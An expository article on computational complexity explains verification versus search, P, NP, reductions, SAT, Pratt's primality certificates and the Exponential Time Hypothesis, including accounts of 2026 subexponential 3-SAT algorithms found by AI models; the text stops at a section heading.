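# Search and verification in computational complexity: when checking an answer is easier than finding it

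## Problems, running time and reductions

Computational complexity theory is the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, and how those amounts grow as the problem gets bigger. Much of it concerns the difference between finding an answer and checking one, which is familiar from puzzles. A person can check a finished Sudoku in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving one can take hours, though *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) reports mean solving times of 8 and 23 minutes on two websites. Checking only that every row, column and block adds up to 45 is not enough, because a grid filled entirely with 5s would pass, as Williams (2026) points out in *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough*.

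The gap between finding and checking an answer also appears outside puzzles. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The short essay *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives this example and then suggests that an unreliable generative AI system may be good enough when its answers are far easier to check than to produce.

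Stating the difference between checking and finding exactly requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the solver. Solving time measured in seconds or minutes does depend on the solver. Pelánek's solvers needed minutes for a single grid, but Pelánek remarks that a fairly simple program solves 1,000 of them in under a second.

### Size and running time

A computational problem is a family of questions of the same form, such as Sudoku, and an instance is one of those questions, such as a particular Sudoku grid. The size of an instance, written $n$, is the length of its description, formally measured in bits. Arora and Barak (2007), in the standard textbook *Computational Complexity*, encode the number 34 as 100010, and a network as a table with one row and one column for each point and a 1 wherever a link joins two points. For networks, people usually count the points instead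 of the bits. The size of a number is its count of digits, not its value, and the difference is large. A 1000-digit number fits on a page, but trying every possible divisor up to its square root takes around $10^{500}$ steps.

An algorithm is a fixed list of mechanical rules that works on every instance. At each step it reads or writes a symbol and moves on to the next rule, and its running time is the number of steps. The Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, makes this precise, but its details matter little here. The worst-case running time $T(n)$ is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any instance of size $n$. This is a strict standard, because $T(n)$ is large even if the algorithm is slow on only one instance of each size.

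Ordinary Sudoku has no interesting $T(n)$, because every instance has the same size. Williams is careful to tell students that claims about growth apply only to generalised Sudoku, where the grid can be 16 by 16, 25 by 25 and so on without limit.

The exact value of $T(n)$ depends on minor details, such as whether a step handles one binary digit or one decimal digit. Big-O notation leaves these out. $f(n) = O(g(n))$ means that, for some constant $c$, $f(n) \le c \cdot g(n)$ for every sufficiently large $n$. For example, $100n^2 + 24n$ is $O(n^2)$, because $c = 101$ works from $n = 24$ onwards. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time is $O(n^k)$ for some fixed power $k$. Complexity theory usually uses polynomial time to stand for "fast", and the usual example of "slow" is exponential time, such as $2^n$.

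| Steps | $n = 10$ | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| $n^3$ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $2^n$ | 1,024 | about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

On an input of size 10, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps and one that takes $2^n$ steps need about the same time. At size 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes the cubic one in a thousandth of a second and needs some 40 trillion years for the exponential one. Faster hardware hardly helps the exponential algorithm. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle instances ten times as large with the cubic algorithm, but only about ten units larger with the exponential one.

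Running time is a property of an algorithm, and one problem can have many algorithms. The school method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about $n^2$ steps. Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do essentially better. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) recounts that Karatsuba refuted this in 1962 by cutting each number in half and using three half-length multiplications instead of the obvious four. Repeating this on the halves reduces the total to about $n^{1.58}$ steps. Later methods reached $O(n \log n)$, which many experts believed was the best possible. Then in October 2026 OpenAI released a still faster algorithm, found by one of its models. In both cases experts mistook the best known running time for the best possible, and the same may be true of any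 problem that seems hard only because nobody has yet solved it quickly.

### What growth rates leave out

Big-O notation hides constants, which can be very large. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published the $O(n \log n)$ multiplication method in 2019. According to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019), a blog post on the result, their estimates take effect only for numbers at least $2^{1729^{12}}$ bits long, which is far more bits than the roughly $2^{270}$ particles in the observable universe. Harvey and van der Hoeven had not tried to tune the method, and they sketched ways to lower the threshold a great deal, but nobody multiplies numbers close to that long. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic.

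The 2026 improvement is large in theory but tiny in numerical terms. It replaces the factor $\log n$ by $(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ was $2^{-182}$ in the first write-up. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considers this a huge advance, exponentially larger than the gains of the previous two decades, and it is one in terms of growth. Yet even for a number with one bit for every particle in the universe, the new factor is smaller than the old one by less than one part in $10^{54}$.

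Conversely, a running time of $1.001^n$ is exponential, but it stays below $n^2$ from $n = 2$ until $n$ is nearly 20,000.

### Four kinds of problem on one graph

Arora and Barak introduce their subject with a dinner party. The possible guests and their conflicts can be drawn as a graph, with a point, called a vertex, for each person and a line, called an edge, between any two who don't get along. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, which here means a group of people who all get along. In an example with five possible guests, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva, four pairs don't get along: Ada and Ben, Ben and Cleo, Cleo and Dan, and Dan and Ada. Eva gets along with everyone.

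This graph illustrates several kinds of problem. A decision problem has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether there is a peaceful party of at least three. Here the answer is yes, but for at least four it is no. The search problem is to find such a party of at least three, for instance Ada, Cleo and Eva. The counting problem is to find the number of peaceful parties of three, which is two, since Ben, Dan and Eva also form one. The optimization problem is to find a largest peaceful party, which here has three members.

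With five people, anyone can settle all of this by eye. With 100 people and 50 chairs, there are about $10^{29}$ possible groups, but checking one group means looking at only 1,225 pairs. Most of the theory deals with decision problems, because a yes-or-no answer keeps the definitions short. Arora and Barak concede that some tasks are hard to express as decision problems, but they still find the format surprisingly expressive.

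### P and reductions

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Whether a problem is in P can depend on small differences in wording. If the party always has three people, trying every trio takes $O(n^3)$ steps, so the problem is in P, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the version where the party's size $k$ is part of the input.

Alan Cobham defined the class, and Jack Edmonds made a similar proposal in a 1965 paper on pairing off as many vertices of a graph as possible along its edges. Listing every possible pairing takes exponential time, while Edmonds's method needed at most about $n^4$ steps. He called algorithms like his "good", but warned that a rigid criterion could hold back useful algorithms that failed to meet it. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, argues that complexity theorists forgot this warning: an algorithm that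 takes $n^{1000}$ steps runs in polynomial time, but no one would call it good.

Arora and Barak had answered this objection years earlier. They observe that when someone shows a natural problem is in P, the running time is usually around $n^3$ or $n^5$, and that in the few cases where the first algorithm took $n^{20}$ steps, a better one soon followed. No theorem guarantees this pattern, which comes from the problems people have happened to study. Their stronger argument is that a polynomial-time program that calls polynomial-time subroutines still runs in polynomial time, which would not hold if the limit were a fixed power such as $n^3$.

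The same property makes reductions work. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, the dinner party problem, with $k$ as part of the input, reduces to the clique problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains $k$ vertices with an edge between every two of them. The translation removes every edge of the party graph, adds an edge between every two people who had none, and keeps $k$ the same. Edges now join people who get on. A group has every possible edge inside it now exactly when it had none before, so a peaceful party of $k$ exists exactly when the new graph has a clique of $k$. For the five guests, the new graph joins Ada to Cleo, Ben to Dan, and Eva to the other four. Its only triangles are the two parties of three. The translation processes each pair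 of guests once, which for 100 guests means 4,950 pairs.

Anyone with a fast algorithm for clique can therefore solve independent set quickly by translating it into clique and running that algorithm. It follows that if independent set has no fast algorithm, neither does clique, and in this sense clique is at least as hard. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. Translating the new problem into a hard one doesn't show this, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

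In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow imagines having to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. With the size fixed at 300, that takes polynomial time, roughly $n^{300}$ steps for $n$ users, which gives some support to Recht's argument. Fortnow writes that Clique (the general version of this problem, with any group size), colouring a map with three colours, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities and tens of thousands of other problems all reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

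Reductions are also useful in practice. *Reducing the generalised Sudoku problem to the Hamiltonian cycle problem* (2016) translates Sudoku grids into graphs, so that solving a puzzle becomes finding a round trip through every vertex exactly once, a problem with several very efficient solvers. Williams represents a 9-by-9 grid with 729 variables that are each 0 or 1, one for each combination of cell and digit, and writes the rules as 324 equations.

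### Satisfiability

Two-valued variables are also the material of the best-known problem in the field. In SAT, short for satisfiability, an instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true (1) or false (0), and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. In 3-SAT the formula is a string of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins at most three terms by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. Here is a small instance with four variables:

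$$F = (x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$$
$$\text{and } (\text{not } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3 \text{ or not } x_4) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or not } x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$$

Suppose somebody proposes the assignment 1, 1, 0, 1, meaning that $x_3$ is false and the others are true. We can confirm that it satisfies the formula by looking once at each of the four clauses. The first clause holds because $x_1$ is true, the second because $x_4$ is true, and the third and fourth because $x_3$ is false.

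Without a proposed assignment, the obvious method is to try all $2^4 = 16$ assignments, which could take 64 clause checks. Each clause of $F$ rules out exactly two assignments, and no assignment breaks two clauses, so eight assignments work, including 0, 0, 0, 0. If no assignment satisfied a formula, this method would have to try them all. With 100 variables, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ assignments. Checking one is still fast, because there are fewer than 1.3 million different clauses with three of the 100 variables.

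Better algorithms than this have long existed, and the theory advanced considerably in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, a day apart, released algorithms for 3-SAT that run in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts a formula's satisfying assignments, and the formula is satisfiable if that number is not zero.

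These statements are about growth, so the warning about constants applies to them. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm just tries all the assignments on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to do anything else.

A $2^{o(n)}$ running time is not necessarily polynomial. Whether 3-SAT is in P was still open in early December 2026. This is one form of the P versus NP question, where NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check quickly. Fortnow points out that either answer could disappoint in practice: P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two might differ while existing SAT solvers still work well on the formulas people care about.

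## NP: problems whose solutions can be checked quickly

Peaceful dinner parties, satisfying assignments and finished Sudoku grids are all easy to check once somebody has written them down. NP is the class of decision problems with this property. To define it, complexity theorists identify a decision problem with the set $L$ of its "yes" instances, so "$x$ is in $L$" means that the answer for $x$ is yes. $L$ is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the verifier, such that for every instance $x$

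$$x \in L \iff V(x, w) \text{ accepts for some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|).$$

The bars stand for length. A $w$ that $V$ accepts is a certificate for $x$, or in some texts a witness.

In the dinner party problem, a certificate for a party of size $k$ is a list of $k$ guests. The verifier checks that the names are all different and that no two guests on the list are in conflict. With 100 guests, seven bits are enough to identify each person, so a list of 50 takes only 350 bits. The check is the same regardless of where the list came from or how long it took to find.

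### Why the definition needs each condition

If certificates could have any length, and the verifier's running time could grow with that length, a certificate could show that a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes it true, by listing every assignment next to a clause that it breaks. Each line is easy to check, but a formula with 100 variables would need about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ lines.

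Without the limit on certificate length, the halting problem would qualify too. This is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm solves it. If a program does stop, a complete record of its run is a certificate, but no algorithm can work out in advance how long that record might be. Stephen Cook observed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, the 1971 paper that founded this part of the theory, that removing the length limit turns NP into the recursively enumerable sets, which are the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can eventually confirm. With the limit, an algorithm can at least solve every problem in NP by brute force, running $V$ on every possible certificate, of which there are fewer than $2^{p(n)+1}$.

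The verifier has to be fast because a slow one would not need a certificate. To check that a formula is unsatisfiable, for example, it could ignore $w$, try every assignment and accept if none worked. The class would then contain every problem that an algorithm can solve, however slowly.

The verifier must also never accept when the true answer is no. A dinner party verifier that doesn't check for repeated names would accept "Ada, Ada, Ada, Ada" as a party of four, although the five guests in the earlier example have no such party. Arora and Barak describe a subtler mistake that students make with unsatisfiable formulas. The proposed certificate is a single assignment, and the verifier accepts if the assignment fails to satisfy the formula. The certificate is short and quick to check, and the verifier accepts every unsatisfiable formula, but it also accepts many satisfiable ones. The four-variable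 formula $F$ from the section on satisfiability has eight satisfying assignments, but 0, 0, 1, 0 breaks its first clause, so the verifier would wrongly accept $F$ as unsatisfiable.

The definition is therefore asymmetric, because a "yes" instance needs only one certificate $w$ that works, while a "no" instance requires every possible $w$ to fail.

### Certificates for composite and prime numbers

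For SAT the certificate is a satisfying assignment, and for clique it is a list of $k$ vertices. For deciding whether a number is composite, a pair of factors works if the verifier checks that neither is 1. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, describes a silent talk that Frank Cole gave to the American Mathematical Society in 1903. Cole wrote out the calculations of $2^{67} - 1$ and $193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$, and the results agreed. The audience could follow this in a few minutes, but finding the factors had taken Cole "three years of Sundays".

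It is much less obvious what could certify that a number $p$ is prime. A list showing that every possible divisor fails would be exponentially long. Pratt's solution uses the remainders when powers of a number $x$ are divided by $p$. Suppose $x^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 and no smaller positive power does. Then the first $p-1$ powers of $x$ leave $p-1$ different remainders, none of which shares a factor with $p$. There are only $p-1$ remainders other than 0, so these include every number from 1 to $p-1$, and $p$ must be prime. Conversely, every prime has such an $x$.

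Testing all the smaller powers would take far too long, but the verifier doesn't have to. The smallest exponent that gives remainder 1 always divides $p-1$, so it is enough to test the exponents $(p-1)/q$, where $q$ runs through the prime factors of $p-1$. The certificate therefore consists of $x$, the prime factors of $p-1$, and a certificate of the same kind for each of those factors. Pratt's example for 47 looks like this:

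| Prime $p$ | $x$ | Factors of $p-1$ | Remainders on division by $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 2 × 23 | $5^{46} \to 1$, $5^{23} \to 46$, $5^{2} \to 25$ |
| 23 | 5 | 2 × 11 | $5^{22} \to 1$, $5^{11} \to 22$, $5^{2} \to 2$ |
| 11 | 2 | 2 × 5 | $2^{10} \to 1$, $2^{5} \to 10$, $2^{2} \to 4$ |
| 5 | 2 | 2 × 2 | $2^{4} \to 1$, $2^{2} \to 4$ |

The lower rows are necessary because a verifier that didn't check that the factors are prime could accept a false claim that 340 is prime. It would then test 341 by checking only that $2^{340}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341 and that $2^1$ doesn't. Both are true, so it would accept 341 as prime, although 341 equals 11 × 31.

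Pratt proved that the certificate takes at most $4 \log_2 p$ lines. It stays short because the prime factors of $p-1$ multiply to $p-1$, so together they have about as many digits as $p$. A prime with 1,000 digits needs fewer than 13,300 lines. Some lines involve enormous powers, but the verifier can compute each power by repeated squaring in at most 6,642 multiplications, keeping only the remainder after each multiplication. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) gives the argument, including a bound on the certificates' size, in a form that a computer can check.

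Producing the certificate is harder than checking it, because it requires the factors of $p-1$. In 1975 Pratt knew of no efficient and reliable way to tell primes from composites. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test in 2002, as Johnson (2012) recounts in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*. For almost three decades, then, primality had a fast check but no known fast solution.

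### Guessing machines

The letters NP stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Cook (2022) explains in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the P versus NP problem that the original definition used nondeterministic machines, which have more than one possible move at some steps. Such a machine accepts an instance if at least one sequence of moves ends in acceptance. Given the formula $F$, it could set each of the four variables to 0 or 1 and then check the clauses. Eight of the 16 possible runs succeed, so the machine accepts $F$.

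The two definitions give the same class. If a nondeterministic machine accepts $x$, the list of its choices is a certificate, because an ordinary machine can follow the same choices and check that they lead to acceptance. Conversely, a nondeterministic machine can use its choices to write down a $w$ and then run $V$ on it. Arora and Barak warn that nondeterministic machines don't model any physical device.

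### The hardest problems in NP

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

One NP-complete problem follows almost directly from the definition. Each instance consists of a program, an input $x$, a length limit and a time limit, and the question is whether some $w$ within the length limit makes the program accept $x$ within the time limit. To reduce any problem in NP to this one, it is enough to attach that problem's verifier to the instance. Arora and Barak find this example of little use because it is so closely tied to the definition of a machine. In 1971 Cook found a far more surprising example, SAT, which appears unrelated to machines.

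The proof has to turn an instance $x$ of any NP problem into a formula, using only the fact that the problem has a verifier $V$. Cook's formula does this by describing the steps of a computation. A formula with one variable for each bit of the certificate and one clause to rule out each certificate that $V$ rejects would also be correct, but it would be far too long, since a 350-bit certificate could require up to $2^{350}$ clauses. Cook described a nondeterministic machine's computation, but the construction is easier to follow for a verifier.

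A Turing machine's memory is a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and its head reads one square at a time. The machine's state determines which rules it follows next. If $V$ takes at most $T$ steps, it uses at most $T$ squares, so its run fits into a table with a row for each step and a column for each square. The formula has a variable for each possible fact about this table. The variable $P^i_{s,t}$ means that square $s$ contains symbol $i$ at step $t$, $S_{s,t}$ means that the head is on square $s$ at step $t$, and $Q^i_t$ means that the machine is in state $i$ at step $t$.

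Some clauses ensure that the variables describe a possible table, in which every square holds exactly one symbol and the machine has one head position and one state at each step. Others constrain the first row, putting $x$ in the opening squares and leaving the next $p(|x|)$ squares open for the certificate. A further clause requires the machine to end in its accepting state.

The remaining clauses tie each row to the next one. Suppose a rule sends the machine from state 4 to state 9 whenever it reads a 1. For square 7, this becomes

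$$\text{not } Q^4_t \text{ or not } S_{7,t} \text{ or not } P^1_{7,t} \text{ or } Q^9_{t+1}.$$

The clause is false only if the machine reads a 1 on square 7 in state 4 and then fails to enter state 9. Similar clauses specify the symbol the machine writes and how its head moves, and keep all the other squares unchanged. Each clause needs only a few variables, because a single step of a Turing machine changes so little.

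If some certificate makes $V$ accept, filling the table with that run of $V$ satisfies every clause. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula describes a table whose first row contains $x$ and some $w$. The clauses for the rules force each later row to be what $V$ would have produced, and the last clause ensures that $V$ accepts. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when $x$ has a certificate, and the certificate can be read off the first row of any satisfying assignment.

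The formula's size is polynomial in the length of $x$, because the number of clauses grows roughly as $T^3$ and $T$ is polynomial in that length. For a verifier with three symbols, ten states and a limit of 1,000 steps, the formula has about four million variables. Arora and Barak construct a smaller formula, of size $O(T \log T)$.

From here, ordinary reductions are enough. The four-term clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$ or $d$" can become two three-term clauses, "$a$ or $b$ or $z$" and "$c$ or $d$ or not $z$", where $z$ is a new variable. If any of the four terms is true, some value of $z$ makes both new clauses true, and if all four are false, one of the new clauses is false whatever $z$ is. Repeating this step turns any SAT instance into a 3-SAT instance.

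Arora and Barak then reduce 3-SAT to the dinner party problem. Three variables have eight possible settings, and a clause with three terms rules out one of them, so each clause supplies seven guests, one for each setting that satisfies it. Two guests conflict if they come from the same clause or give different values to the same variable. A formula with $m$ clauses is satisfiable exactly when $m$ of these guests can form a peaceful party. $F$ has four clauses, so there are 28 guests and the party needs four of them. The assignment 1, 1, 0, 1 gives one such party, which consists of the guest for $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1, x_3 = 0$ from the first clause and the guest from each of the other three clauses that agrees with the assignment.

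Planning a dinner party is thus NP-complete, and so is clique, by the reduction that swaps edges and gaps.

### Karp's list and Levin's

In a new introduction to his 1972 paper *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, reprinted in 2010, Richard Karp recalls seeing at once that many familiar problems probably played the same role as SAT. He showed that 21 problems are NP-complete using a tree of reductions, the subject of his later essay *P Versus NP*. Johnson counts 19 of them as new, including graph colouring, Hamiltonian circuits, the knapsack problem and subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Karp called such problems "polynomial complete". The computer scientist Donald Knuth disliked the name and held a postal vote on "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous", but the write-in "NP-complete" won.

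Karp was frustrated that he could not classify linear programming, graph isomorphism (whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices) or primality. Linear programming and primality turned out to be in P. In 2007 Arora and Barak still listed graph isomorphism as a problem nobody had placed in P or proved NP-complete.

Leonid Levin, then a student in Moscow, independently reached much the same results. Soviet researchers had argued for years about *perebor* (exhaustive search). In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin recalls that Sergei Yablonsky, a powerful science official, claimed to have proved in 1959 that some problems of this kind take exponential time, and that Andrey Kolmogorov disputed the claim. In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot (1984) sees a gap between Yablonsky's theorems and the conclusions he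 drew from them.

According to Trakhtenbrot, Levin presented his results at seminars in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971. The journal received his paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), in June 1972. It fits the results into two pages by omitting the proofs. "Sequential search" is a mistranslation of *perebor*, but it remains in the cleaner English version that Lance Fortnow made with the AI model Claude and that *The Levin Translation* (Computational Complexity, 2024) describes.

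Cook and Karp worked with yes-or-no questions, while Levin concentrated on finding solutions. A search problem in his sense is to find, for a given $x$, a $y$ that is not much longer than $x$ and has a property that an algorithm can check quickly. He named six "universal" problems to which all the others reduce. One of them is to fill in a grid of numbers, given the numbers along its border and rules about which numbers may be neighbours. Cook's table of a computation is nearly a puzzle of this type, since it also has a fixed edge and local rules.

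### Easy problems and "no" answers

NP contains every problem in P. If a fast algorithm can solve a problem, the verifier can simply run that algorithm and ignore the certificate, which can be empty. A problem's membership in NP therefore limits how hard it can be without making it hard. Arora and Barak's examples include both easy problems and NP-complete ones:

| Question | Certificate | Difficulty of deciding |
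|---|---|---|
| Does a path connect two given points of a graph? | The path | In P |
| Is this number composite? | A factor | In P |
| Do some rational numbers satisfy these linear inequalities? | The numbers | In P |
| Do some 0s and 1s satisfy these linear inequalities? | The 0s and 1s | NP-complete |
| Is there a round trip of at most this length? | The trip | NP-complete |

We can't judge how hard a solution is to find from how easily it can be checked. For both questions about inequalities, the verifier substitutes the proposed values and does some arithmetic. Rational solutions can be found in polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions in 0s and 1s would prove that P equals NP.

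The definition also requires no evidence for a "no" answer and, as Trakhtenbrot stresses, places no condition on how hard it is to reach one. If someone proposes 50 guests out of 100 and two of them are enemies, the host learns only that this group won't work. Another group of 50 might still work, and there is no obvious short way to show that none does. Primality is an exception, because factors certify that a number is composite and Pratt's certificates show that it is prime. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP.

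The summary "checking is easier than finding" is thus too broad, because a path through a graph is also easy to find, and an unsatisfiable formula may have no short proof to check. More precisely, some problems with fast checks seem to have no fast solution, but nobody has proved this, so P versus NP remains open. Karp wrote in 1972 that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems on his list are intractable, in a passage that Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005) reproduces.

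## How much harder finding is than checking

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, whenever an algorithm can quickly check solutions to a problem, some algorithm can also quickly decide whether a solution exists. Most complexity theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved either answer.

### A proven gap

Finding is provably harder than checking in a simpler setting, where an algorithm searches a list of $n$ bits for a 1 and can only look up entries one at a time. If somebody says that entry 412 is a 1, one look confirms it. Without such a hint, the algorithm needs $n$ looks in the worst case. If it has seen only 0s and stops with one entry unread, that entry could be a 0 or a 1. The algorithm gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

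A quantum computer can do better, because it can look up many entries in superposition. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{n}$ lookups, or around 800 for a list of a million bits. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that any quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ lookups.

SAT resembles this problem. A formula with $n$ variables describes a list of $2^n$ bits, one for each assignment, with a 1 wherever the assignment satisfies the formula. For the four-variable formula $F$ used earlier, the list has 16 entries, eight of them 1s. If algorithms could only test assignments, the look-up bound would apply, so every SAT algorithm would need $2^n$ tests and P would differ from NP.

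But a SAT algorithm can use the formula to rule out many of the $2^n$ possible assignments at once. A single clause with three terms rules out an eighth of them. In 2-SAT, where clauses have at most two terms, an algorithm doesn't need to search the assignments at all. The clause "$a$ or $b$" means that if $a$ is false, $b$ must be true. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when chains of such implications lead from some variable being true to it being false, and from it being false to it being true. An algorithm can trace these chains in polynomial time, even though there are still $2^n$ possible assignments.

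A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible way of exploiting the structure of a SAT formula, including those nobody has thought of. A paper in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove P ≠ NP by showing that SAT takes at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for any constant $\delta$ below 1. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, reject the argument because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

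### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 3-SAT, algorithms have beaten brute force for decades. The usual method is to branch on a clause. To satisfy "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", either $a$ is true, or $a$ is false and $b$ is true, or both are false and $c$ is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables, so the number of cases for $n$ variables satisfies

$$T(n) \le T(n-1) + T(n-2) + T(n-3),$$

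which grows as about $1.84^n$. Monien and Speckenmeyer's algorithm, published in 1985, arranges matters so that after the start it can branch on clauses with only two terms left. The last term of the sum disappears, which leaves the recurrence of the Fibonacci numbers and a growth rate of $\varphi^n$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, uses this algorithm to illustrate how one can beat exhaustive search and still take exponential time. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives the best later bounds, which lower the base further.

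| Method for 3-SAT | Growth | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | $2^n$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | $1.618^n$ | $7.9 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Best deterministic algorithm | $1.328^n$ | $2.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Best randomized algorithm | $1.307^n$ | $4.3 \times 10^{11}$ |

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base could not keep falling towards 1. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as the claim that, for some constant $c > 0$, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{cn}L^{O(1)}$, where $L$ is the length of the formula. If true, ETH implies P ≠ NP, but it is a much stronger claim. A companion conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), is that the best possible base for $k$-SAT, where clauses have up to $k$ terms, approaches 2 as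 $k$ grows.

Researchers have used both hypotheses to estimate how hard other problems are. For instance, a reduction from 3-SAT to independent set produces a graph whose size is proportional to that of the formula, so a $2^{o(n)}$-step algorithm for independent set would contradict ETH. Hundreds or thousands of published lower bounds rest on arguments of this kind.

The speaker in the undated talk *On the Strong Exponential* believed SETH was false, called this the minority opinion, and joked that the chances of being proved wrong in their lifetime were nil.

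### How AI models refuted it

ETH fell in October 2026 to the 3-SAT algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had found them independently. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens of output without human input. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same bound for both papers. For every fixed $k$, the algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a $k$-SAT formula in time

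$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This is $2^{o(n)}$, so no constant $c$ satisfies ETH. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of $n$, the $\log\log n$ factor disappears.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains OpenAI's main idea with a formula of two clauses, "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or $x_3$". Each clause scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two scores and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is five. The first clause's score can be written as $1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$, a polynomial that is also defined when the inputs are not 0 or 1.

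Suppose we now replace $x_2$ in the second clause with $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$. At $T = 0$ this is the original formula. At $T = 1$ the second clause becomes "$x_3$ or $x_3$", so the two clauses no longer share a variable and the total is the product of their separate counts, $3 \times 1 = 3$. In general the total is $5 - 2T$. An algorithm given the value 3 and the slope $-2$ at $T = 1$ can follow the line back to 5 at $T = 0$ without counting the original formula directly.

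In a large formula the line becomes a curve of higher degree, and reconstructing it takes several values of $T$ and higher rates of change. Hard formulas also don't separate completely at any value of $T$, so the algorithm summarises each group of variables with a few numbers, such as how many are true, and tries every combination of these summaries. Once the summaries are fixed, it can count each group separately. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer summaries or fewer values of $T$ requires more rates of change. OpenAI's construction keeps the work from all three well below $2^n$. This method gives a slightly weaker bound than the one above. OpenAI proves the stronger bound in an appendix by combining tables of numbers along a network.

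Anthropic's algorithm also works with a network of tables. It divides the formula into clusters, gives each cluster its own copies of the variables it uses, and adds tests that the copies agree. To avoid a brute-force search over the copies' values, it rewrites the agreement tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes less computation to evaluate, and merges clusters one term at a time. It then repeats the method on the merged clusters. Majdoddin traces the square root in the final bound to this recursion. Each level squares the number of clusters $K$ that the method can handle, which doubles $\log K$, and multiplies the exponent by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. Two levels therefore quadruple $\log K$ and halve the exponent, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. Since $\log K$ can be at most a fixed fraction of the logarithm of the formula's size, the bound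 contains $\sqrt{\log n}$.

### What changed in theory and in practice

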